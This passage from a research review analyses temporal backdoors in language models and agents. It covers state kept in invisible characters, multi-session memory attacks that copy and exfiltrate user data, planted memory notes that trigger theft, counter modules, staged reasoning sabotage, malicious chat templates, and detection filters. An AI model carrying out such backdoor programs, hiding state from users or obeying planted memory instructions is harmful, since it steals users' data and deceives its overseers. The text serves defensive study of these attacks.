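The comparison also favours the tuned models because GPT-4o labelled the data, and the tuned models were trained on its labels. The signs are broad concepts, and people could disagree about whether a nervous supplier counts as one that refuses to deliver. The tuned models could learn how GPT-4o labelled such cases, whereas GPT-5.2 had to infer this from short descriptions of the signs. This may be why GPT-5.2 stayed at about 66% for setting bits however much reasoning it used. Some of its "errors" could be reasonable readings of the query.

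The way Salem and colleagues split the data might also have helped the tuned models. Each query appears once on its own and five times with different states. They don't report whether they kept all versions of a query together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the inputs at random, nearly every test query also appeared in the training data, and the models could have memorized which signs it contained.

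A test on real messages from business owners would deal with both problems. The tuned models' lead would probably shrink, as it did in the document-sorting study, where the tuned model's lead over the frontier models fell to 7.4 points on real-world data.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model choice, because Salem and colleagues didn't try the prompt on the small models or fine-tune a large one. Among the six fine-tuned models, size made little difference to record-keeping, with only 2.2 points between the best and worst. Size may have mattered more for the payload. When the state was full, Qwen3-0.6B produced the payload in 90.1% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 97.1%.

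Salem and colleagues looked for side effects by comparing each backdoored model with a clean version tuned on the same ordinary data. The average loss differed by less than 1% on 10,000 held-out examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. An owner who ran only this check would see nothing wrong. But the check measures how well a model predicts ordinary answers and doesn't cover changes in what the model refuses or how it handles long tasks.

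The Alpaca answers presumably contain no hidden characters, so training on them may also have taught the models to write a record only for questions that resemble the synthetic business queries. If the owner of a struggling shop asked such a model to shorten a pasted plan, it might return the plan without the record. The published tests wouldn't detect this, because every input with an earlier state also contained one of those queries.

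Fine-tuning can clearly teach a model to write eight invisible characters, but that result may not carry over to encodings that are harder to spot, such as a subtle code in prose. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to hide secrets in ordinary wording, using a scheme designed to be hard for outsiders to decode. The models conveyed the exact secret in only 19% to 43% of cases.

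### From one reply to a whole chain

Salem and colleagues supplied the earlier states themselves, so no model ever had to continue from a record it had written in a previous session. The published figures are for single steps. To estimate how a chain would go, one can use the formula that Sinha and colleagues give for long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. For eight replies, the best fine-tuned model and the best prompted one would give

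0.908⁸ ≈ 46%

0.811⁸ ≈ 19%.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning off would get all eight right about once in 11,000 chains.

Even these figures are slightly generous, because the first reply in a chain has no earlier state and belongs to the harder bit-setting test. With the right figure for that step, the estimates become

0.820 × 0.908⁷ ≈ 42%

0.658 × 0.811⁷ ≈ 15%.

The bigger problem with the calculation is that it requires eight perfect records, when an attacker only needs the state to become full at roughly the right time.

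Suppose a model misses a sign 10% of the time but makes no other mistakes. If the user mentions each of the eight signs once, all eight bits end up set in 43% of chains. People in financial trouble tend to mention it more than once. If the user mentions each sign twice, the chance of missing it both times is 1%, and all eight bits end up set in 92% of chains.

Bits set by mistake make activation more likely, because they never clear. Suppose the user has mentioned seven signs, the eighth will never apply, and each reply has a 1% chance of wrongly setting the last bit. After 20 more replies, the payload will have appeared in about 18% of such chains. A real time bomb would therefore probably fire more often than the 46% estimate suggests, but some of those activations would come too early. The published scores don't distinguish missed signs from invented ones, so nobody can work out how far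 the two errors offset each other.

The accuracy of each step would also change as the state fills. In the carrying test, a model can make mistakes by miscopying the old bits or misreading the new message. But a misreading does no harm where the old bit is already 1, which is true of half the bits in a random state. Llama 3.1-8B got 2.8% of bits wrong when there was no earlier state. With perfect copying, it would therefore get about 1.4% wrong in the carrying test. It actually got 1.5% wrong, so nearly all its mistakes seem to come from misreading the message. By contrast, o3-mini got 12.1% of bits wrong, where misreading alone would explain about 3%, so it evidently had trouble copying.

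If a model copies well, later steps should be less prone to error than early ones, because fewer bits can still go wrong. Errors may also cluster, because a user who describes a problem vaguely in one session will probably do the same in the next.

The formula is also doubtful because Sinha and colleagues found that models that didn't reason became less accurate as their own earlier mistakes piled up in the conversation. Reasoning removed this effect, and deleting the history reduced it. The effect would be weaker in a time bomb than in a long conversation, because each session usually contains only one old record.

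A model can complete a full sequence of steps less often than its single-step scores suggest. In Dai and colleagues' main attack, Llama-3.1-8B's scores for the separate steps multiply to 96%, but the model followed the whole program in only 82.7% of complete runs.

Real inputs are also messier than the test inputs. The prompted time bomb checks for the record at the start of the input, but many people type their request first and paste the old document below it, which would put the record in the middle. Salem and colleagues didn't test whether the models would still detect it there.

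### Follow-up work in 2026

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments as of early December 2026. Dai and colleagues came closest with a three-condition version, which succeeded in 97% to 100% of complete runs but keeps its state in an agent's memory store. Imu and colleagues cite the time bomb, but their controller-based attack does not replicate it.

Research on prompted models suggests that a replication on a wider range of models would give mixed results. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) asked 13 models to hide secret strings in harmless-looking text. The models refused about a fifth of the requests and botched about a quarter. Salem and colleagues don't report refusals separately, so a low score on their tests could mean that a model refused to keep a hidden record rather than that it was unable to. An attacker might get around such a refusal by rewording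 the prompt.

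## Backdoors that advance across sessions through an agent's memory

A time bomb that hides its state in replies depends on users to paste the right reply back in. An agent with persistent memory doesn't need users to do this, because the software loads its saved notes into each new session. The agent can also record its state in ordinary text, without a secret encoding.

### How memory reaches a new session

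OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It keeps long-term memory in a text file, MEMORY.md, which it loads at the start of a session. The model remembers only what the agent has saved to disk, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. Similarly, the coding agent Claude Code starts each session by loading the user's standing instructions and the notes that Claude wrote earlier, according to Anthropic's documentation.

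*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) calls this unconditional loading. With conditional loading, a note enters the context only when something triggers it, such as a search that matches the note to the user's message. A backdoor that tracks its progress works best with unconditional loading, because its record is unrelated to what the user asks next.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted notes meant to change an agent's actions and had a separate model choose which notes to load. The model chose the planted note in 94% to 98% of sessions on a related subject, but in only 13% to 18% of sessions on an unrelated one. A backdoor that kept its state in this kind of memory would be unable to read it in most sessions on unrelated subjects.

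A memory file gives an attacker more freedom than old replies do. Because there is only one current copy, the agent can erase a mark or replace the whole record, which lets the backdoor return to an earlier state. The file can also hold stolen data. But a user who opens the file can read the record.

Text in a memory file doesn't degrade over time, so a saved instruction can keep affecting an agent in later sessions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, gave agents emails and other content containing hidden instructions to save, then opened five fresh sessions for each task. GPT-5.4 saved the instruction to its memory file in only 3 of 36 tasks, but acted on it at the same rate in all five later sessions. Qwen3-235B saved it in 24 tasks and acted on it in 14 to 17 of them in each session, with no steady decline. The rates were stable partly because each session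 repeated the same follow-up request with the same memory file, so the model received nearly the same input five times.

A memory file in daily use is less predictable. OpenClaw loads a shortened copy of MEMORY.md if the file grows too long, and by default a background process merges and replaces older entries. OpenClaw also leaves out a memory file if its records mark the file as untrusted. Any of these behaviours could remove a backdoor's state or keep it out of the context.

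### A theft as a Mealy machine

Dai and colleagues designed their main attack for an agent that never has file access and network access in the same session. An ordinary backdoor that tried to read a file and send it out in a single session would fail. The attack therefore has to record its progress and continue only when the agent has the tools for the next step.

Written as a Mealy machine, the attack is a set of rules of the form

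(state, observation) → (next state, action).

The observation here is whether the attacker's starting string is present and which tools the agent has. The whole attack fits in six rules:

| State | Observation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | No starting string | None | Untriggered |
| Untriggered | Starting string present | Save the string and the new state | Collecting |
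| Collecting | No file tools | Wait | Collecting |
| Collecting | File tools available | Copy the target information into memory | Sending |
| Sending | No network tools | Wait | Sending |
| Sending | Network tools available | Send the information to the attacker | Done |

The agent's response to an observation depends on its current state. When it has access to files, it copies the target information if it is collecting, but not if it is waiting to send. The attacker supplies the starting string once and does nothing more.

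Each test run lasts five sessions. The first contains the starting string, the second lacks file tools, the third has them, the fourth lacks network tools and the fifth has them. If everything works, the state goes

untriggered → collecting → collecting → sending → sending → done.

### Learning one transition at a time

Dai and colleagues made each training example a single session that covers one transition, so no example contains a complete attack. The session begins with the required state, and any stolen data, already in memory. The agent carries out that one step, updates the memory if necessary, and then does the user's ordinary task.

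Each transition is thus a small, ordinary backdoor. Its trigger is a certain state in memory and certain tools, and its payload is an action and usually a new state. When the software loads that new state into a later session, the state becomes part of the next backdoor's trigger. Memory links the steps across sessions, much as web pages linked the steps within one task in Chain-of-Trigger.

Training on complete attacks could give a model hundreds of examples of waiting and very few of sending, because the backdoor might wait ten sessions for a tool in one run and not wait at all in another. An attacker who builds the examples for each transition separately can choose how often each one appears.

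The method requires little training data, but the attacker must control much of it. The main attack used 1,000 examples, 800 of which taught some part of the attack.

### Branches, loops and accumulated conditions

Three further programs test other structures. In the branching program, the agent can collect the information from files or, if it has no file tools, from email. Both routes lead to the same sending step.

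The looping program is the one described earlier that checks a saved record's version number and goes back to collecting if the record is out of date. The accumulating program is the three-condition version of the time bomb.

The table gives the share of complete runs in which every step followed the program. The first row averages three rounds of 100 runs, and the others come from one round of 100.

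| Program | Sessions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (main attack) | 5 | 82.7% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Branching | 5 | 74% | 82% | 88% | 99% |
| Looping | 7 | 66% | 26% | 90% | 91% |
| Accumulating | 3 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

These scores are strict. For instance, a run fails if the agent rewrites its state in a session where it should only wait, even if the stolen data eventually reach the attacker. Judged only by whether the correct data were sent out, the main attack succeeded in 74.0% to 96.7% of runs.

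Qwen2.5-7B's 26% score on the looping program overstates how hard loops were for that model. Only 47 of its runs completed the first session correctly, before any loop could begin. All 34 runs still on course at the version check correctly went back to collecting. Llama did have trouble with this step, and 13 of its 86 remaining runs failed there. Dai and colleagues report one trained version of each model for each program, so a low score could also reflect an unlucky training run.

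The near-perfect scores for accumulation come from the easiest test. All the tools were available in every session, so the agent never had to wait for one. Each session also revealed exactly one new sign, and neither the training examples nor the test runs included sessions with a repeated sign or no sign. Most of a real time bomb's sessions would be of these kinds, and an agent that damaged its record during them would still score perfectly on this test.

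Dai and colleagues also trained two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, for OpenClaw, where MEMORY.md holds the state. Both completed the main attack in 85% of runs. The agent ran on the official OpenClaw software, but with simulated external tools and with background tasks and additional memory features switched off. The results therefore don't show whether the state would survive OpenClaw's routine tidying of its memory.

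On general-knowledge questions, the models backdoored by the main attack scored within one percentage point of the originals. In WebShop, a simulated shop, three of the models improved slightly, but Llama's average score fell from 55.3 to 42.4. A buyer who compared the backdoored Llama with the original on agent tasks would notice that something had changed but wouldn't know what it was.

### False starts

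For an attack with several stages, Dai and colleagues count two kinds of false activation in runs without the string that starts the attack. The first is any action that belongs to the attack, such as writing one of its markers to memory. The second is an attempt at the final step.

In the main attack, the first false-activation rate ranged from 0% to 7.3% across the four models, and the second from 0% to 0.7%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rates, at 12% and 3% on the branching program and 10% and 4% in OpenClaw. The looping program had no false activations of either kind.

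A false start is less risky for the attacker than a payload that appears at the wrong time, because it may leave only an odd line in a memory file. It could still set off the rest of the attack in later sessions, but most false starts in these tests did not, perhaps because the agent wrote an incomplete record or the run ended first.

The tests also remove the starting string without trying a similar one in its place, so they can't show how precisely the models learned it. A model that started the attack after any random-looking five-character code could start it by accident in an office that handles many order numbers.

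### Removing one transition

Dai and colleagues tested how far the transitions depend on one another by retraining each model, each time replacing the examples for one transition (starting, collecting or sending) with ordinary examples. The transition whose examples had been replaced failed in all 100 test sessions on all four models.

These zeros were almost certain in advance, because a model that has never seen an example of the sending step presumably doesn't know the attacker's address, and it can't work it out from the other steps.

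Among the remaining transitions, the scores for collecting and sending stayed within two percentage points of their earlier values, but the score for starting fell from 95% to 78% on Qwen2.5-7B when the collecting examples were missing. The steps are therefore largely separate skills, though starting seems to benefit from training on the others.

Disabling one step stops the attack from finishing but doesn't make the agent safe. If a defender disables the sending step, the agent still copies private information into its memory and leaves it there. Dai and colleagues recommend auditing agents across sessions because a single session may show little more than a file read or a network request.

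### Why complete runs fail more often than their parts

Llama's scores for the five separate transitions of the main attack multiply to

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.96 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 96%,

compared with 82.7% for complete runs, as noted earlier. The products for the other three models are also higher than their results, by between 2 and 17 points.

The gap comes from the two steps that handle the stolen data. The "in a run" columns in the next table give the success rate among runs that had gone correctly up to that point.

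| Model | Collecting, alone | Collecting, in a run | Sending, alone | Sending, in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 93% | 98% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Nearly all of Llama's loss occurs in the collecting step, where it must find the target information, copy it into memory and change the state.

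The separate tests used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. In the complete runs, it picked tokens partly at random, weighted heavily towards the probable ones, so an occasional unlucky choice could spoil a step that would otherwise have worked.

However, randomness probably doesn't explain most of Llama's loss. The complete runs of the looping program used greedy decoding, and Llama still lost 14 of its 100 runs the first time it had to collect. The comparison is inexact because the looping program used a separately trained model.

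The contents of memory are a likelier cause. In the separate tests, the researchers wrote the memory themselves, whereas in a complete run the agent inherited whatever it had written in earlier sessions. Llama's recorded state was correct in every run when the collecting session began, but the file may also have contained notes from the user's ordinary tasks, or the correct state in a slightly different form from the training examples. Repeating the collecting step with greedy decoding on the memories from the complete runs would test this directly. If Llama again succeeded about 85% of the time, the contents of memory would be the cause.

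Qwen2.5-7B had a different weakness, usually collecting the data but often failing to send them correctly. Each of the three rounds used a new random 20-character string as the target, and the success rate for sending varied between 78% and 93%. Some strings may be harder for this model to copy, but the random choices of tokens also changed between rounds.

Whatever the cause, multiplying such a model's scores for single steps is not a reliable way for a tester to estimate its danger. The same fact is discouraging for an attacker, because a program with more steps has more places where an untidy memory can interfere.

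### A backdoor that strengthens as memory fills

Memory can carry a backdoor's state even if the agent never explicitly records the backdoor's progress. In *EvolvAttack*, Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into three small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models run agents that use screenshots to operate apps and websites and consult a memory of their past actions.

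The trigger combines a small coloured patch on the screen with earlier cases of the attacker's chosen action in the memories that the software retrieves. The model is trained to act normally when only one of these is present.

At first the memory contains no such cases, so the patch almost never has an effect. But the model is also trained to take the attacker's action a small fraction of the time when it sees the patch with a clean memory. The software saves that action like any other. The next time the patch appears, the search may retrieve the saved case, which makes the model more likely to repeat the action and add another case.

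The attack succeeded 0.5% of the time before any memory had built up and more than 95% of the time within 100 interactions. The state in this design is the amount of contaminated memory, which grows through feedback. To a user reading the log, the contaminated memory would look like a list of the agent's past actions.

A tester could meet the backdoor's condition at once by putting a few past cases of the attacker's action into the agent's memory and then showing it the patch. Zou and colleagues' argument that a tester must replay a long series of interactions containing the patch is therefore too strong, for the same reason as the claim about the time bomb. Trying each action is feasible because an agent has a limited set of them, but guessing what the patch looks like is much harder.

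The need for repeated triggers also limits the attack in practice, because the patch has to keep appearing on the user's screen. Dai and colleagues' attacker only has to show the agent a string once.

### Planted notes in an unmodified model

Some attackers plant text in an agent's memory instead of changing the model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a kind of backdoor that is created after the model's release. The attacker only needs the agent to read a document, web page or email that contains the planted text.

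In Pulipaka and colleagues' attack, the text makes an assistant save a false fact about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. In later sessions, the assistant treats this as a genuine preference. The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, the software loads it in a later session, and the assistant acts on it.

How often a false memory was saved depended heavily on the model and the kind of memory. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories meant to change what an agent does, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

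Once the software had loaded a memory of the second kind in a session on a related subject, the six models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. This widely quoted range leaves out every attack that failed earlier. With a separate program managing the memory, Claude saved 5.5% of these memories, and the software loaded 94% of planted memories in related sessions. Claude then acted on 60% of those it received, so that overall

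0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 3%

of attacks succeeded. Across all six models, the rate for the whole attack ranged from 3% to 66% in related sessions and from 0% to 5% in unrelated ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They picked these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is.

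A planted note can also contain its own trigger. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) simulates an assistant that reads and sends email. One malicious email causes the assistant to save an instruction that stays dormant until the user brings up money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. The table gives the success rate when 100 ordinary sessions separated the malicious email from the sensitive message.

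| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of notes, always loaded | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts, loaded by search | 80% | 85% |
| Pieces of past conversations, loaded by search | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history, kept in the context | 100% | 60% |

These 100 sessions added new material to the memory, unlike the five identical sessions in Xu and colleagues' test, so the results are better evidence that a dormant note can last. They also show that conditional loading does not block a note on the same subject as its trigger, because a search for tax advice tends to find a note about tax.

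Success rates varied widely around the averages. When Das and colleagues shuffled the ordinary sessions and repeated the test 20 times with recent history as the memory, 14 repetitions reached a 100% success rate and the rest were much lower. An automated search had tailored the emails to each model and type of memory. Emails designed for GPT-5-mini worked less well on the larger GPT-5, with success rates from 0% to 70%.

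These attacks work much like a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until a condition holds, the attacker is absent when it does, and testing the agent with an empty memory finds nothing. The main difference is that clearing the memory removes a planted note for good but only resets a backdoored model's progress, so the model can start again the next time it meets the trigger. The two also differ in whom they affect, since a note affects the user whose agent saved it and a backdoored model affects anyone who downloads it.

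Most planted notes also have simpler conditions than the programs described earlier. Once the note is in place, a single message about tax sets off the theft, and the agent doesn't have to count anything or complete steps in order. Dai and colleagues suggest that planted instructions could run similar programs, but they did not test this. The prompted time bomb shows that some models can keep a record when instructed to. The model would have to follow a note with such instructions again in every session. That may not be a large obstacle, because most of the models that saved a malicious instruction in Xu and colleagues' tests went on to follow it.

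## Counters and controllers that delay activation

Program code shipped with the model can keep a backdoor's state in an ordinary variable, such as a count of how many times the trigger has appeared, instead of passing it through text. The model never reads or writes that count, so it can't miscopy it. But the attacker has to get the extra code running on the victim's computer, where someone may read the code.

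### A counter attached to a classifier

Ding and colleagues published their counting module in March 2026. They attached it to BERT, an older language model, which in this experiment classified texts rather than writing replies.

The module checks each input for four rare strings and adds one to its count if exactly two appear. Until the count reaches the threshold, the module hides these strings from the model, so the model gives its normal label. After that, whenever two of the strings appear, the module adds a large constant to the score of the attacker's chosen label and lowers the other scores.

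The table gives results on four datasets with a threshold of 500. The last two columns are attack success rates, first over all triggered inputs and then over those that came after activation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored | Success, all | Success, after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
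| OffensEval | 85.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 100% |

The gap between the last two columns depends mostly on how many triggered inputs the test contains. If the first 500 triggered inputs on OffensEval all failed and 99.8% of the rest succeeded, an overall rate of 89.3% would mean the test contained about 4,750. With ten times as many, the overall rate would be almost 99%.

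A separate run of 700 triggered inputs gives better evidence of the delay. The payload almost never appeared before the 500th input, apart from a few cases after the 400th. From the 500th on, it appeared nearly every time.

The high success rates after activation are unsurprising, because BERT's own scores usually lie between −10 and 10 and the constant is about ten times as large, so the module overrides the model. The researchers also trained the classifier on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, although the attacker in this scenario has no control over the victim's training data. The poisoning probably contributed little, since the constant would have determined the label anyway.

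### Checking the formula

The paper doesn't describe the threshold as a simple count. It defines a function that falls as the count O rises,

T(O) = a / (O + 1)ᵇ,

where a sets the starting value and b sets how fast it falls. The backdoor activates once T(O) drops below a cutoff c, and the number of sightings required is

O\* = ⌈(a/c)^(1/b) − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, for example, T is 25 after the first sighting and reaches 1 after the ninth, so O\* is 9.

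The settings in the paper don't give 500. All three rows below use b = 2.

| Source of the settings | a | c | O\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, as printed | 0.000025 | 500 | 0 |
| Sensitivity test, as printed | 250,000 | 500 | 22 |
| Likely intended values | 250,000 | 1 | 499 |

The first settings would produce no delay. The last row fits the experiment well, because T(O) equals 1 at 499 sightings and first drops below 1 at 500. A stray minus sign in the exponent of a and a mix-up between the cutoff and the desired count would explain the printed values.

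The condition for activating the backdoor also changes, from T(O) < c in the method section to T(O) ≥ c in the theoretical section. Since T(O) only falls, a backdoor using the second condition would start active and later go dormant. The formula for O\* fits the first condition, so this too looks like a mistake.

A third problem is harder to explain as a typing error. The published activation rule divides T(O) by c, rounds down to get a period of at least 1, and activates the payload when the count is a multiple of that period, rather than using O\* directly. With the likely intended values, the payload would first appear at the 62nd sighting, then at every second sighting from the 288th and every sighting from the 353rd. The published curves show almost no activation before the 400th sighting, so the experiment must have used different values or a different rule, perhaps a simple test of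 whether the count had reached 500.

None of this casts much doubt on the basic finding. A program can count to 500 and then change a classifier's output without any special function. Because T(O) only falls, "T(O) is below c" means the same as "O has reached a certain number".

The errors undermine the claim that a, b and c give an attacker precise control over timing. Anyone who tried to reproduce the delay from the printed formula and settings would get a different result. The sensitivity test doesn't support the claim either, because its results don't include when the payload first appeared under each of the six settings. They include only the accuracy on clean inputs, which barely changed, and the success rate after activation, which was 99.2% every time.

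### Common words and the length of the delay

Ding and colleagues argue that a delay lets an attacker use everyday words as triggers. If an ordinary backdoor responded to "the", it would spoil nearly every answer, and the first test would reveal it. A delayed backdoor would pass that test because the model responds normally to "the" until the count is high enough.

Once active, though, a delayed backdoor would be as conspicuous as one without a delay. The delay only postpones discovery until after release. This suits an attacker who needs one profitable day, as in the example of a chatbot that promotes a fraudulent stock, much better than one who wants to steal data quietly for years.

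The researchers tested rare strings rather than common words because the usual measures need one set of inputs with the trigger and another without it, and almost every English text contains a word like "the". A simple test could avoid this problem by comparing a classifier's accuracy on the same texts before and after the trigger's 500th appearance.

They also suggest that the attacker can schedule the activation to coincide with a particular event. But the module counts occurrences of the trigger, so the date depends on how quickly the service receives messages containing it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 and one message in ten contains the trigger. A service with 1,000 messages a day would reach the threshold after 100 days, and one with 100,000 messages a day would reach it on the first day.

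Restarts make the date even harder to predict, because the count returns to zero when the model reloads. A large service may also run many copies of the model, each with its own count. If 1,000 sightings a day are spread evenly over 20 copies, each copy needs 200 days without a restart to reach 10,000. The attacker could solve both problems by saving the count in a shared file, but the file would be another trace to find.

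The prototype also doesn't show that the attack works on a chat model. Raising one score is enough when the output is a single label. But a chat model produces hundreds of tokens, and raising the score of one token would make the model keep repeating it. For the attack to produce a convincing stock tip, the counter would have to pass some signal to a model that can write one.

### A controller that degrades reasoning in stages

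Imu and colleagues designed the Cancerous Backdoor, which connects a counter to a text-generating model. The attacker fine-tunes the model and installs a controller in the software that prepares the model's input. The controller looks for eight harmless phrases, such as a request to put the reasoning in numbered steps, and records which ones have appeared.

When a message contains one of the phrases, the controller adds a hidden token that stands for the current stage. The model has learned a different behaviour for each of the four tokens. If a message contains none of the phrases, the controller adds no token and the model answers normally, even after all eight phrases have appeared.

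The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on science questions (EntailmentBank), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The last three columns give the share of responses that showed the intended behaviour, averaged over the three models.

| Phrases so far | Reasoning | Answer | EntailmentBank | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct | 91% | 99.5% | 86% |
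| 3–4 | Missing a step | Correct | 76% | 95% | 96% |
| 5–6 | Contains errors | Correct | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| 7–8 | Contains errors | Wrong | 97% | 99% | 92% |

The first stage is normal behaviour, although its training examples contained deliberate spelling mistakes, such as "Therfore", that also appeared in the model's output. The percentages imply small samples of about 30 responses per model at each stage on EntailmentBank and GSM8K, and about 70 on PrOntoQA. A score of 25 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 66% and 93%.

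When none of the phrases were present, the backdoored models answered 86% to 100% of questions correctly. The paper gives no matching figures for the models before fine-tuning, so the effect on ordinary performance is unknown.

The controller does all the counting. When the researchers removed the hidden tokens, the final stage's success rates on EntailmentBank fell to between 0% and 3%. The model had learned four behaviours but, without the tokens, had no way to choose the right one.

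This division of labour makes the sequence more dependable than one that an agent has to record for itself. The researchers checked pairs of responses on either side of each change of stage. On EntailmentBank, 82% of responses just before the third stage and 78% of those just after it were as intended. If the two were independent, both would be right in

0.82 × 0.78 ≈ 64%

of pairs, which is what the researchers found. Dai and colleagues' agents did worse in complete runs than their scores for single steps predicted, probably because they inherited their own untidy notes. A mistake in the Cancerous Backdoor's reasoning has no effect on the controller's count.

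The paper describes the controller in two incompatible ways. In the pseudocode, only a message with a new phrase gets a hidden token, so the model would give at most two final-stage answers, one for the seventh phrase and one for the eighth. In the worked example, repeated phrases also get a token, and the final stage returns whenever any phrase appears. The example also counts two new phrases in one message as two, so a tester who knew all eight phrases could put them in a single message and reach the final stage at once.

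It is also unclear whether the controller counts each user's phrases separately. If all users share one count, a new user could get a wrong answer after typing a single phrase, because other people had already typed the other phrases needed.

The gradual design may make the backdoor easier to detect than a plain counter, which gives no warning before it activates. A company that checks only final answers would notice nothing until the fourth stage, but someone who reads the reasoning could find missing steps and contradictions before any answer is wrong.

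### Malicious chat templates and other shipped code

Both designs assume that a victim will run the attacker's code. This can easily happen with chat templates, because most people who download a chat model also run its template, and few have a reason to read it. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in the format they studied. An earlier version of their work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*.

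Their altered template adds hidden instructions when it finds a trigger phrase and otherwise produces exactly the same output as the original. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

The researchers also tested the attack on agents. In one case study, an agent bought two items from a simulated shop, and the attack was set to trigger when the card-number and security-code fields appeared at checkout. In all four runs, the agent sent the shopper's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase as usual. In three other runs, which never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often worked only on the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning.

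*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to make models misclassify texts, with success rates of up to 100% across six open and three closed models. In both studies the trigger was present in a single input, so neither built a temporal backdoor. A template receives the whole conversation each time it runs, so it could in principle test for a ninth turn without any fine-tuning. But it stores nothing between requests, so it couldn't keep a count across sessions as the other two designs do.

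A persistent counter needs code that keeps running between requests, and some model packages include such code for legitimate reasons. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). New model designs, such as DeepSeek-R1, often need it. If the user allows the code to run, it has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. None of the five platforms in the study fully isolates it.

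An attacker with that much access could steal files directly, without waiting for a counter to reach 500. A hidden counter makes more sense for someone who wants the damage to look like the model's own mistake, or who is targeting the model's advice.

Attackers can also build malicious logic into the structure of the network. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component. Such a component could detect a trigger in the current input, but it would need somewhere to store a number to count triggers over time. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built a version that passes information between different users' requests when the model processes them in the same batch, which is not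 the same as storing it for a later session.

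## Detecting temporal backdoors

Most backdoor detectors assume that a trigger in an input produces the payload immediately, which Ding and colleagues call the "immediacy assumption". In a temporal backdoor, the events that make up the trigger may be days apart, and the last may be an ordinary request. Researchers have tried some older detectors on these backdoors, with mostly poor results. Other methods examine a model's weights or activations, or search through sequences of inputs, but there is little evidence yet of how well they detect triggers that depend on earlier interactions.

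### Filters on the user's messages

An input filter checks or rewrites a message before it reaches the model. Four filters appear in studies of temporal backdoors:

- ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. It measures the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, then removes each word in turn and measures again. If p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ the perplexity without word i, the word's score is p₀ − pᵢ. ONION deletes words with high scores, such as a stray "cf" in a film review.
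- Back-translation translates the message into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.
- STRIP mixes the message with several harmless texts and compares the model's answers. A trigger tends to force the same answer every time, so answers that hardly vary are suspicious.
- RAP adds a rare word that normally lowers the probability of the attacker's target answer. The probability falls less if the message contains a trigger, so a small drop is suspicious.

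The table gives attack success rates with and without each filter, and a dash marks a combination with no published rate. The ranges cover four models, except the ONION range for input length, which covers three settings of the filter. The third row is for 5% poisoning. The last row is for one dataset and counts only inputs after activation.

| Trigger | No filter | ONION | Back-translation | STRIP | RAP |
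|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth turn | 96.0–99.4% | 95.5–99.8% | 94.8–99.6% | – | – |
| Input length | 100% | 90.5–98.9% | – | – | – |
| Word in the model's reply | 83.8–100% | 84.2–100% | 71.0–97.4% | – | 81.6–100% |
| Count of rare strings | 99.2% | 96.9% | – | 97.3% | 97.8% |

The first row is unsurprising because Lu and colleagues' trigger depends on the number of turns, and ONION and back-translation change the words of a message.

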